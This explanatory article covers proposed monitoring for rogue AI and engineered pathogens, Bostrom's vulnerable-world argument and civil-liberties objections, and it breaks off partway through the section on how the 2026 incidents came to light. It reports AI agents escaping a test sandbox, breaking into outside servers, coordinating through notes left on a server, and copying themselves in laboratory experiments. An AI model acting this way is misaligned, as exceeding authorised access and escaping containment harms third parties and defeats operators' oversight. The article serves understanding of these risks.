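# Monitoring for Rogue AI and Engineered Pathogens: Proposed Systems, Civil Liberties and Safeguards

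## What would be monitored, and why two threats are named together

Monitoring for rogue AI and engineered pathogens relies on systems, some already running but most only proposed, that are meant to detect two dangers early enough to intervene. One is an AI system acting outside the control of the people who run it. The other is a germ built or altered to hurt people. The systems range from the mildest, which would require a handful of AI companies to report their accidents, to the most extreme, which would put a camera on every person. In 2026, governments, AI developers and security services pushed for several of the milder ones. Civil liberties organisations worry mainly about what officials do with such tools out of public view.

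### The two threats

*Rogue AI* means an AI system that takes significant actions its operators did not authorise and cannot readily stop. In July 2026, for instance, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test got onto the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, OpenAI detected the unusual activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

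Many engineers dislike the word "rogue". Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University quoted in Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), said that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and blamed lax security. Bernard Montel of the security firm Tenable called the label "a dangerous way of deflecting blame", as quoted in TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Both have a point about responsibility, and the definition does not change who is responsible. It depends on what the operators authorised and does not imply that software has motives.

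*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. An operator who finds a rogue agent after a week and switches it off still has control. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, gave Boston 25 News the usual hypothetical example, in which an AI system arranges to run on hardware rented from a cloud provider, so its developer has no machine to unplug. Palisade Research has demonstrated part of this scenario in the laboratory by having AI models break into computers and copy themselves onto them, though the researchers had planted the security flaws beforehand (Euronews, 2026).

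An *engineered pathogen* is a disease-causing organism that someone has deliberately built or modified, in this case to cause harm. The example is again fictional, from an exercise that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, presented at the Munich Security Conference. As the Romanian newspaper Adevărul retells it in *Arma care ar putea distruge omenirea*, a dissident group hides behind a new company that holds every licence it needs to order synthetic genetic material, and uses AI to alter a respiratory virus. Unusual clusters of illness come to light only weeks later. By the time a vaccine arrives, a little over a year on, more than 850 million people have caught the virus and 60 million have died. These figures are invented, although the researchers involved judged the scenario highly plausible.

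### Why one argument covers both

The two threats are paired partly because of the scale of harm each could cause. An ordinary attacker can do harm roughly in proportion to the people, weapons and money they have. A virus or a self-copying program isn't limited in this way, because each infected person or machine can infect others. A small team in one rented laboratory, or a single program, might therefore do damage that once took an army.

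Authorities may also get little warning. In the Munich script, the virus has a head start of weeks. With software, the company responsible can be slow to report an incident. UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not tell Australian authorities until September 2026 that one of its agents had entered a government health statistics portal in June.

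Deterrence is also weak against both threats. States deter one another by threatening to punish, which works only if the attacker can be found and cares about being punished. A group that expects to die, or that hopes nobody will trace the outbreak, may not care. Software running on strangers' machines has no territory to lose, and its makers may never have intended the attack. If punishment after the fact cannot be relied on to deter attacks, defense has to depend more on early detection, which is the case for monitoring.

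The two threats are also directly linked, because AI may put biological expertise within reach of people who lack it. To demonstrate this, Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, took test tubes of pandemic ingredients to a White House briefing in 2023. He said a chatbot had supplied the recipe. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) opens with this episode. In an essay earlier in 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that cyber risks had arrived, that biological risks "may soon follow", and that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind.

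The two threats mostly require different kinds of monitoring, however. Making a pathogen takes materials and a laboratory, and its victims fall ill where doctors can see them. A copied AI model needs processors and electricity, and its victims may notice only that a device has slowed down. Neither sewage sequencing nor a register of chips would therefore detect both. The AI service itself is the one place where a single monitor could see both threats, since a person may ask for help with a virus there and an agent may start attacking a network. Elsewhere the link is mostly political, because fear of one threat makes a system that can detect only the other seem more urgent.

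### Two senses of "dual-use"

"Dual-use" normally describes goods with both civilian and military applications. In arguments about monitoring, it can also mean that one system guards against both threats, as when a developer reviews how people use its chatbot. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse alongside cyber operations among seven kinds of harmful activity that the company had disrupted on its service since December 2025.

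*Dual-use monitoring* can also mean monitoring justified by rogue AI and engineered pathogens whose tools could serve ordinary surveillance that its sponsors never mentioned. Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, filters all Russian traffic through equipment on telephone and internet companies' networks, under the name "technical means of countering threats". According to the Russian news site Sibnet's *Нейросеть начнет фильтровать трафик россиян*, the regulator planned in 2026 to spend 2.27 billion roubles on adding AI to this equipment, so that it could recognise banned content disguised as legal content and slow down individual addresses. This is not *function creep*, the use of data or powers for purposes other than the one that justified them, because the equipment was always meant to block content. But a national filter against AI-run malware would need equipment in much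 the same places.

Being "dual-use" in the first sense counts in favour of a system, because the same spending provides two protections, but being dual-use in the second sense counts against it. A sponsor who praises a system as dual-use in the first sense has not answered the objection based on the second.

### Five levels of reach

Proposals become easier to compare when sorted by how far into ordinary life they extend.

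1. Developers and laboratories. The watcher sees only the organisations that build AI or handle pathogens. Australia's government wants AI companies to report rogue-agent incidents to the organisation affected and to the Australian Signals Directorate, its electronic intelligence agency, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). Mandatory reporting of dangerous AI behaviour was among the 18 recommendations that the government published on 10 November, as UA.News reported.

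2. Chokepoint suppliers. A *chokepoint* is a stage that a dangerous activity must pass through and that few suppliers control, such as DNA synthesis or cloud computing. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House issued in July 2025, would require research institutions with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen the sequences and verify the customer. Such verification is a *know-your-customer check*, a supplier's duty to establish who a customer is and whether the purchase has a legitimate purpose. The front company in the Munich exercise, with its papers in order, is the sort of customer that such a check would have to see through.

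3. Network traffic. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre plans a "Cyber Shield" that would scan critical British internet addresses for exposed weaknesses and automatically block domains known to be malicious, according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*. An older policy paper, *Zero Botnets*, argued for international cooperation in taking down networks of hijacked machines. The British plan concerns faults in machines and known bad addresses, which is a good deal less than reading messages.

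4. Personal devices and conversations. The concrete case is a practice already in use: AI developers look for misuse in what customers ask their models, as Anthropic does. *Client-side scanning*, in which software checks content on a user's own device before encryption or sending, would go further in the same direction.

5. Continuous observation of every person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described such a system in 2019, with wearable cameras and microphones for all.

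Six proposals under discussion in 2026 are at level 3 or below. Four of them are at level 1: the Australian reporting duty; a British plan to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, described in Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*; the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit; and the external audits in a voluntary accord between the White House and leading AI companies. The American check on DNA orders is at level 2 and Cyber Shield is at level 3. A seventh scheme, the developers' review of conversations, reaches level 4. None of the seven comes near level 5. This list covers only prominent schemes, but the official debate is clearly about the narrower kinds of monitoring.

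Monitoring may not stay at level 1. Anyone can download an *open model* and run it privately, and requiring its developer to report reveals nothing about that copy. Attackers could run the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 locally to write fraud scripts and phishing emails, according to an analyst quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). As open models improve, level 1 becomes less effective on its own, and pressure grows to extend monitoring to suppliers, networks and eventually devices.

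### Who is asking for more monitoring

In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", quoted at length in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, Amodei started from the Hugging Face attack. He warned that within six to twelve months, a more capable and equally misaligned swarm of agents might be able to take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A *botnet* is a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control.

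Many computer scientists doubt the claim in that form. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Misra pointed out that the internet has no central switch and runs on many makers' routers and operating systems, and John Thickstun of Cornell University said that agents would somehow have to obtain scarce advanced chips. In October, Anthropic partly answered these doubts with experiments that pooled the computing power of cheap household devices to run AI models, as summarised in The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). Small models, of 30 billion parameters or fewer, managed many of the separate tasks of self-replication but could not reliably complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it on a simplified network from which the testers had removed some security measures. Anthropic projected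 that small models could also complete it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "a more than hint of vendor exaggeration" in the work, according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026). Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, also considered the threat less novel than it seems. Human criminals have built botnets on this scale before. Jacobs (2025), in *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks*, described a botnet of hijacked Android TV boxes that grew from 74,000 devices in 2023 to more than 10 million by 2025, when Google reported dismantling it. After the authorities broke up another botnet, rival operators quickly recruited up to 95,000 of its machines.

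The evidence supports a smaller claim than Amodei's. A large, hard-to-remove botnet that runs partly without human direction could plausibly appear soon, but no one has come close to demonstrating control of the entire internet. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told CBS News that an attack need not cover the whole internet to be a disaster. The difference still matters for monitoring, because defenders already fight botnets with level 3 tools, while the threat of a whole-internet takeover invites proposals to monitor everything.

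MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has taken up both threats. Its head, Sir Ken McCallum, spoke in 2025 of autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control", as quoted in The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025). LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that in October 2026 he named bioweapons as the misuse of AI he gave the most weight, though he said it had not yet happened, and then turned to the risks from AI itself. He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre within MI5, whose job, he said, is to "separate the bluster from the realities", as reported in CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026).

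Ministers and legislators mostly base their case on cyberattacks. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, thinks it "likely, if not inevitable" that AI agents will breach the country's defences, and wants rules on disclosing incidents, TechRadar reported. Two American senators, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, asked the White House in November for defensive AI tools and security standards for agents, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). On the biological side, the heads of several AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, signed an open letter calling for more safeguards against AI-derived bioweapons, the Iraqi broadcaster Alsumaria reported in *الخبراء في حيرة بسبب مرض مميت يصممه الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

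*History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, compares present fears with those that followed the attacks of September 2001, when the United States went to war in Iraq over weapons that did not exist and terrorists managed only crude devices of low lethality. The article treats today's warnings as more credible because they come from AI industry leaders rather than politicians. That seems too generous, since those leaders sell the technology and may also sell the defence. Still, hardly any of them are asking for surveillance of the public. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January that Amodei supports "civil liberties-focused legislation" and great caution over surveillance technology.

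### Who objects, and to what

ASPI noted that President Trump has rejected new federal rules on AI companies and that his administration fears a slowdown would give China the lead. Civil liberties groups object instead to the state's own use of powerful tools. In June 2026 Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, told a House subcommittee that governments must not adopt powerful AI without strong and clear safeguards for constitutional rights (Richman, 2026, *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans’ Rights from Government AI*). In *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, the London-based campaign group Privacy International objects above all to secrecy. It found that intelligence agencies appear to use AI on vast quantities of public and private data, and that British law exempts them from many of the rules that bind others. The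 group admits that much of this rests on leaks, procurement notices and officials' hints.

Two other American organisations come to this debate from earlier disputes over surveillance. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued in 2013 over the National Security Agency's mass collection of telephone records. Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, have pressed for officials to be required to get a warrant before searching Americans' messages in foreign-intelligence databases. Both disputes were about *bulk collection*, the gathering of data on whole populations without prior suspicion of the individuals involved, rather than about rogue AI or pathogens. *Targeted surveillance* gathers data on a named person, account or organisation because of prior suspicion, for example when investigators get a warrant for one customer's emails after a disturbing order for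 DNA.

The distinction between bulk collection and targeted surveillance is separate from the five levels. A filter on all national traffic is bulk collection at level 3, while a warrant to search one suspect's telephone is targeted surveillance at level 4. A check on every DNA order also begins without suspicion, but it affects a small group of buyers who know about it. AI blurs the line further. Privacy International believes that current tools can probably map relationships, predict movements and pick out intelligence targets from large datasets. If so, agencies can use bulk data to produce the suspicion that targeted surveillance is supposed to start from.

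The objectors want to protect more than privacy, in the sense of control over who knows what about a person. Freedom of speech suffers when people expect to be penalized for what they write. Privacy International notes that in early 2025 American authorities reportedly used AI to review the social media accounts of foreign students with visas. Freedom of association suffers when a map of relationships is used to treat people as suspects because of whom they know. Freedom from arbitrary search protects people even when a search finds nothing. It is violated if software opens the private messages of a million people without grounds, even though the software may expose no secrets if it finds the messages harmless and deletes its copies.

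## The argument for monitoring everyone, and the objections to it

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the University of Oxford, made the best-known argument for overriding such freedoms worldwide. He was writing about technology in general rather than any one weapon or program. His argument reaches level 5, continuous observation of every person, through steps that mostly look modest on their own, though critics have attacked nearly all of them.

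### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are moderately harmful ones or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

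He illustrates a black ball by imagining a different history of nuclear physics. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because physics students would have worked it out. No government could have confiscated all the glass and metal. Sooner or later some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen.

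Bostrom generalises this story into the hypothesis that, if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He defines both devastation and the default condition.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in global GDP that lasts for over a decade. He wanted the definition to describe a loss so bad that even people who distrust state surveillance would accept more of it to prevent that loss. Even the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic together killed less than half that share of the world's population.

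With about 8.2 billion people alive in 2026, 15 per cent means roughly 1.2 billion deaths. The invented pandemic in the Munich exercise killed 60 million, a twentieth of that number. Amodei's botnet would do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, less than 1 per cent of one year's world output. Both scenarios would be terrible but fall far short of the event that Bostrom's argument is about, though a worse pathogen or a more capable AI system might cause destruction on that scale.

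The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for the way the world is now, and it has three parts.

1. Limited preventive policing. States cannot make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
2. Limited global governance. States have no reliable way to solve problems that require all of them to cooperate, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
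3. Diverse motives. Most people and governments act largely from ordinary self-interest, but a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He calls them the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Four types of vulnerability, and two remedies

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when destruction becomes too easy, either because almost anyone can do moderate harm or because a small group can do extreme harm with moderate effort. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, and the world might not count as vulnerable. It would count as vulnerable if the same five people could spend that year making a pathogen that killed billions after a single release.

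In Type-2a, a few powerful actors have the means and the incentive to devastate civilisation. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to track, so that whichever superpower struck first would escape retaliation. In Type-2b, many people each do slight damage that adds up to a disaster, as would happen if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is. Type-0 is disaster through bad luck, such as a physics experiment setting off a reaction that destroys the planet, although physicists consider the chance of that negligible.

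Preventive policing is the remedy for Type-1. Members of the apocalyptic residual do not fear punishment, so the police would have to stop them before they act, which requires someone to see their preparations. Watching citizens does little about Type-2a, where the dangerous party is usually a government. It could even make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. Type-2a requires an institution that can make governments keep their agreements. Type-2b mostly requires the same, because polluters can be held to account after the fact.

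Some dangers would need both remedies. If one release of a virus could kill billions, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens would leave every other country exposed. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it refused because its constitution protects privacy.

For now, the argument for monitoring everyone applies mainly to engineered pathogens, which fit Type-1 well. Rogue AI is harder to place. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that could produce a Type-2a vulnerability, and describes a race in which the leading developer launches a system before it is safe because it fears losing to someone more reckless. Cameras on the public would do nothing about that race, which involves a handful of companies and governments. Rogue AI would become a Type-1 problem only if almost anyone could start a devastating system on ordinary hardware,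 as might happen with open models far more capable than today's.

### The freedom tag

Bostrom illustrates the most intensive form of preventive policing with a device he calls the "freedom tag". Everyone wears one around the neck, and it continuously uploads encrypted video and sound from cameras and microphones that point in all directions. AI software interprets the stream in real time, classifying what the wearer is doing, how their hands are moving and what objects are nearby.

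If the software finds something suspicious, it passes the stream to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag, ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. A wearer who ignores repeated warnings may be arrested. People may take the tag off only in places that other sensors cover, which include most buildings and vehicles. Encryption would not keep messages private, because the cameras would capture what people typed.

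As safeguards, software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until an investigation needs them, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers. In one variant, the software sends an anonymised clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities see it only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. In another variant, only people on a list of heightened concern wear the tag. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways a government could use such a system.

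He thinks monitoring everyone may soon be affordable. If monitoring one person for a year cost about $140, he writes, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. That is roughly right. In 2019 the world had about 7.7 billion people, so the total would have been about $1.08 trillion. That was about 1.2 per cent of world output at market exchange rates (around $88 trillion), and nearer 0.8 per cent after adjusting for price differences between countries. With 8.2 billion people and output near $120 trillion in 2026, the share is just under 1 per cent even at market rates.

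The $140 figure is the weak point, because Bostrom gives it only as a hypothetical and doesn't show how he arrived at it. Human reviewers alone could use it up. Keeping one officer on duty at all times for every thousand people would take about five employees. At $140 each, a thousand people would bring in $140,000, or $28,000 per employee, with nothing left for tags, data storage or police. The system would therefore have to leave nearly all the watching to software. Bostrom also suggests that savings on crime, courts and prisons could outweigh the cost, which is possible if the system works as intended.

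### A reason, not a recommendation

Bostrom concludes only that his argument gives a "pro tanto reason" for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. He adds that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says very little about the drawbacks because, he says, people already know them well, and he does not judge the overall balance. The freedom tag is therefore not a policy proposal, though readers often take it for one.

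Still, the misreading is understandable. According to the policy implications listed at the start of the paper, a general defence against inventions of this sort "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and in some scenarios the system would have to exist before the invention did.

Timing matters most in practice. Bostrom doubts that it would work to refuse universal monitoring until a black ball appears, as a sceptic might propose. A laboratory could publish a harmless-looking result, and a week later a blogger could explain how to kill millions with it. The authorities might have hours or days to respond, while a reliable monitoring system would take years to build. He therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving it largely unused. He also quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warns that home cameras that officials activated only with a warrant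 might operate lawfully for years and still be there for a later government that wanted to use them against the public.

### How many people would do it?

Hardly anyone wants to kill a billion people. Most murderers have a particular victim in mind, and most terrorists have a cause that needs living supporters. But Bostrom argues that the world's population is so large that even a tiny fraction of it could be thousands of people. He calls those who would cause destruction on that scale the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which today would mean more than 8,200 people. He has no data for this figure, but it is surely not zero, since Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

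The danger depends on how many of these people could also succeed. If one in a thousand of the 8,200 had the skill, there would be about eight people to find, but an easier method that raised the share to one in ten would make it 820. The rarity of past attempts is reassuring only while the skill stays scarce, so it matters a great deal whether AI can supply the missing biological expertise.

A large number of attempts also makes monitoring harder to justify. Suppose that 82 people each make one attempt, and that any success would be catastrophic. A system that stopped 99 per cent of attempts would still have a 56 per cent chance of letting at least one through. At 99.9 per cent, the chance would fall to 8 per cent. Bostrom accepts that preventive policing would need "extremely high reliability", but that does not show that any detector could achieve it.

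Bostrom expects little from government efforts to reduce the number of people who want mass destruction. He estimates that halving this group, which he calls the apocalyptic residual, would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many willing people it would take to cause mass destruction with a future technology. It might be one or thousands, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the group reduces it by about 0.3 orders of magnitude, so if the uncertainty spans three to six orders of magnitude, halving makes the difference in 5 to 10 per cent of cases.

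In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, objects that the argument for monitoring everyone treats would-be destroyers as a fixed group. He thinks that totalitarianism creates many of them. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Surveillance could then keep escalating, because heavier policing would radicalise more people, whose existence would seem to justify even heavier policing.

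This suspicion is reasonable, but a novel is weak evidence for it, and Ćirković offers no figures on what has driven real people to attempt mass murder. If, as Bostrom calculates, halving the number of would-be destroyers lowers the risk only slightly, doubling it should raise the risk only slightly. The vicious circle would have to multiply their number many times over to change the case by itself. A smaller increase could be enough where an attack needs a minimum number of people working together, a possibility Ćirković mentions.

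### Steering technology, and building defences first

Bostrom supports trying to develop protective inventions before destructive ones, which he calls differential technological development. For example, he would discourage work on laser isotope separation, because it could make uranium easier to enrich, and speed up work on detecting disease outbreaks. Even a few years' delay in a dangerous field could give defenders time. He thinks this policy would not be enough on its own, because attack may have a permanent advantage over defence in some technologies.

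Defenders of rapid and open scientific progress are more hopeful. They argue that cheap vaccines, better masks and cleaner indoor air could make an engineered virus survivable without surveillance, and that defences against each danger will arrive sooner if more researchers work faster. They also trust officials less. A government that tries to slow dangerous research has to guess which research is dangerous, and its rules will bind law-abiding people first. A ban on laser uranium enrichment, for example, would stop a power company well before it stopped a regime seeking nuclear weapons.

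The problem is the delay between discovering a defence and deploying it. An attacker needs a pathogen to work only once, whereas a vaccine has to reach billions of people. In the Munich script, scientists produced a vaccine a little over a year into the outbreak. Research that sped up attack and defence equally would leave the delay in place. Defences installed beforehand, such as air filtration, avoid this delay, and Bostrom includes them among the work he would promote.

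His defenders sometimes reply more simply that a pathogen masks could stop was never a black ball, because it would not make devastation likely. That follows from the definition, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute and leaves open whether any true black ball exists. The record of past inventions can't settle this, because hundreds of millions of safe inventions show only that the average one carries very little risk, and a single exception would make the hypothesis true.

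Ćirković would rather work out in advance which lines of research lead towards danger, using a map of possible technologies like the "tech trees" in strategy games. He compares it to the rough map of a car that a good mechanic carries in mind and uses to find faults. To draw such a map, researchers would combine expert surveys, patent analysis and simulations, and weigh the results against several conflicting criteria. A team has already used a similar method to choose forecasting techniques for the aerospace industry. The map is attractive mainly because it wouldn't require monitoring anyone, though Ćirković presents it as an addition to Bostrom's framework rather than a refutation of it.

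The mapping faces two main difficulties. First, nobody has ever seen a black ball, so the people drawing the map would lack the experience a mechanic gains from seeing the same faults many times. Second, a map accurate enough to guide regulators would also guide attackers. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can raise the risk by producing dangerous information. If officials kept the map secret, outsiders could not check whether the dangers on it were real. Ćirković places the burden of proof on anyone who calls the mapping impossible, but a government deciding whether to rely on it would surely want proof that it works.

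Bostrom himself lists many more ordinary measures. Governments could require background checks for staff in certain laboratories, track key materials and equipment, tighten know-your-customer rules, and improve the channels for whistleblowers. A few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so that customers would not need their own synthesis machines. These measures all belong to levels 1 and 2. He cautions that they protect against only some scenarios, and perhaps only for a while. They would be useless in the glass-and-battery bomb scenario, where the ingredients are everywhere. But an engineered pathogen still requires equipment and materials that relatively few people buy, so narrow measures can target those purchases.

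### Privacy, and the risk of lasting tyranny

Some philosophers think the loss of privacy would be justified. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu point out that it is much easier to harm people than to help them. Almost any driver could kill several people by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. Science widens this gap by giving small groups the means to kill on a vast scale. They argue that liberal democracies should therefore accept more surveillance and less privacy. They do not think this would be enough, and they also recommend research into improving people's moral motives, which is the part of their work that Bostrom cites.

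Their case is persuasive if people lose only the comfort of being unobserved, but Bostrom expects them to lose more. He suggests that people who believe everything they do is recorded may become cautious and conventional, and that those with unpopular beliefs could no longer stay anonymous. A government could also use the system to protect itself from rebellion. If that government could never be removed, the result would also be a catastrophe.

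The economist Bryan Caplan considered this danger in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter for a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom and Ćirković edited. In extracts on Econlib (2005), Caplan observes that the worst totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. He asks whether this was inherent in such regimes or just good luck.

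Caplan thinks that a totalitarian regime lasts only if it can find successors who still believe in it. While free countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn may weaken their belief. He therefore sees danger in anything that solves the problem of succession, and in any movement towards world government, which would remove the free countries. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, summarising his view, adds that better surveillance and longer-lived leaders could also help such a regime last.

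This is a serious difficulty for universal monitoring. Bostrom's proposal requires every country to take part, because one gap could let a pathogen through. But if, as Caplan argues, the example of countries outside a tyranny wears it down, the completeness that would make the system effective against pathogens would also help a tyrannical government to last. *Singleton*, an essay on world government, similarly holds that a single government would reduce most of the largest risks, but that a stable tyranny equipped with mass surveillance would be an existential risk in its own right.

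Caplan, quoting his chapter on Econlib (2008), put the chance at 5 per cent that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. He called the figure a guess, and told readers that anyone frightened by it was taking him too seriously. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address global problems, considers the risk much lower. Caplan also worried that "overblown doomsday worries" might be used as an excuse for creating such a government.

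Critics also doubt that a government with the power to prevent catastrophes would reliably use it for that purpose. Governments already fail to fix problems within their own borders, often because a small group profits from those problems. Such groups would have more to gain from influencing a world government. A world government might also resist useful inventions that threatened its position, while developing weapons to protect itself. Bostrom himself mentions that a global institution enforcing a ban on nuclear weapons might keep its own arsenal in case a state broke the ban.

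He offers two replies to part of this. First, designers could require several independent parties to approve each use of the system, and could show each official only the information that a legitimate task requires, an approach known as *structured transparency*. Second, a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a frightened government from building a worse one after an attack. One of his defenders suggests, though the paper does not, that stronger surveillance need not be permanent if the danger is unusually high for a time and then recedes. That seems weaker than either of his own replies, because agencies seldom give up powers voluntarily, and people would find it hard to compel an agency that watched them all to do so.

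### A break-even calculation

Whether universal monitoring is worthwhile depends on a comparison of risks. It pays only if

*catastrophe risk removed × loss from catastrophe > tyranny risk added × loss from tyranny + running costs.*

Any figures have to be invented, because Bostrom gives no probability for the catastrophe, and Caplan's 5 per cent is a guess about tyranny from all causes. An example can still show which inputs matter. This one covers a century and measures losses in years of world output. In his discussion on Econlib, Caplan uses a standard value of $10 million per life. At that rate, the 1.2 billion deaths at Bostrom's threshold come to about $12,000 trillion, or 100 years of output. The example assumes that a lasting tyranny would be twice as bad, at 200 years of output, because survivors of a catastrophe can rebuild. Running costs of 1 per cent of output a year add up to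 one year of output over the century.

Suppose that the chance of catastrophe this century is 10 per cent and that universal monitoring would halve it. The benefit is 5 per cent of 100, or 5. If monitoring adds one percentage point to the risk of lasting tyranny, the harm is 1 per cent of 200, or 2. Subtracting that harm and running costs of 1 leaves a gain of 2, so monitoring is worthwhile. Each further row of the table changes only one assumption.

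| Assumption changed | Catastrophe loss avoided | Tyranny loss added | Running costs | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | 1 | +2 |
| Catastrophe risk is 30%, not 10% | 15 | 2 | 1 | +12 |
| Running costs double | 5 | 2 | 2 | +1 |
| Monitoring removes a fifth of the risk, not half | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Monitoring adds 3 points of tyranny risk, not 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 | −2 |
| Tyranny is five times as bad as the catastrophe, not twice | 5 | 5 | 1 | −1 |

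Doubling the price of the tags doesn't change the conclusion, so the debate about affordability matters less than it first appears. A small change in the risk of tyranny does change it. With the other assumptions fixed, monitoring breaks even when it adds exactly two percentage points per century to that risk. Caplan's 5 per cent, spread evenly over a thousand years, is about half a point per century, so monitoring would have to raise his risk about fivefold to reach break-even. That would be a large increase for an ordinary policy, but this one would put a compulsory camera on every person and require an authority strong enough to make every country comply. The conclusion therefore depends on a difference of one or two percentage points in a risk that nobody can measure that precisely.

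Designers also cannot change one input without affecting others. A system that recognises more kinds of suspicious behaviour may catch more plotters, but it will also be better at finding dissidents. Requiring several parties to approve each intervention should lower the risk of tyranny but may slow the response to a real attack.

The table also compares universal monitoring only with doing nothing, which makes it look better than it would beside narrower measures. Suppose that laboratory checks, screening of DNA orders and better ventilation had already cut the catastrophe risk from 10 per cent to 6, and that universal monitoring would lower it only to 5. The tags would then avoid a loss of 1 while still adding 2 in tyranny risk and 1 in running costs, a net loss of 2. To justify them, a government would have to show that a large risk remained after the narrower measures and that watching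 everyone would remove most of it. Bostrom describes imaginary technologies for which both would be true, but does not show that both are yet true of either engineered pathogens or rogue AI.

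## Monitoring for rogue AI: chips, cloud providers and networks

An AI system outside its operators' control needs processors, an account or machine to run under, and a network connection to affect anyone else. A monitor could check records of all of these without watching the whole public, which is why most proposals for finding rogue AI stay at levels 1 to 3. Until 2026 those proposals rested mainly on hypothetical cases. Several real cases occurred that summer, and in some of them the organisations responsible were slow to work out what their own agents were doing.

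### How the 2026 incidents came to light

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a test at OpenAI. The company wanted to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, so it switched off some safeguards and ran the agents in a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to have no open route to the internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the trouble began in training runs two months before the attack. On 12 May an agent that was missing a file left a note on an internal server asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into an unplanned message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the same server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed message board activity and forbidden connections around that time.

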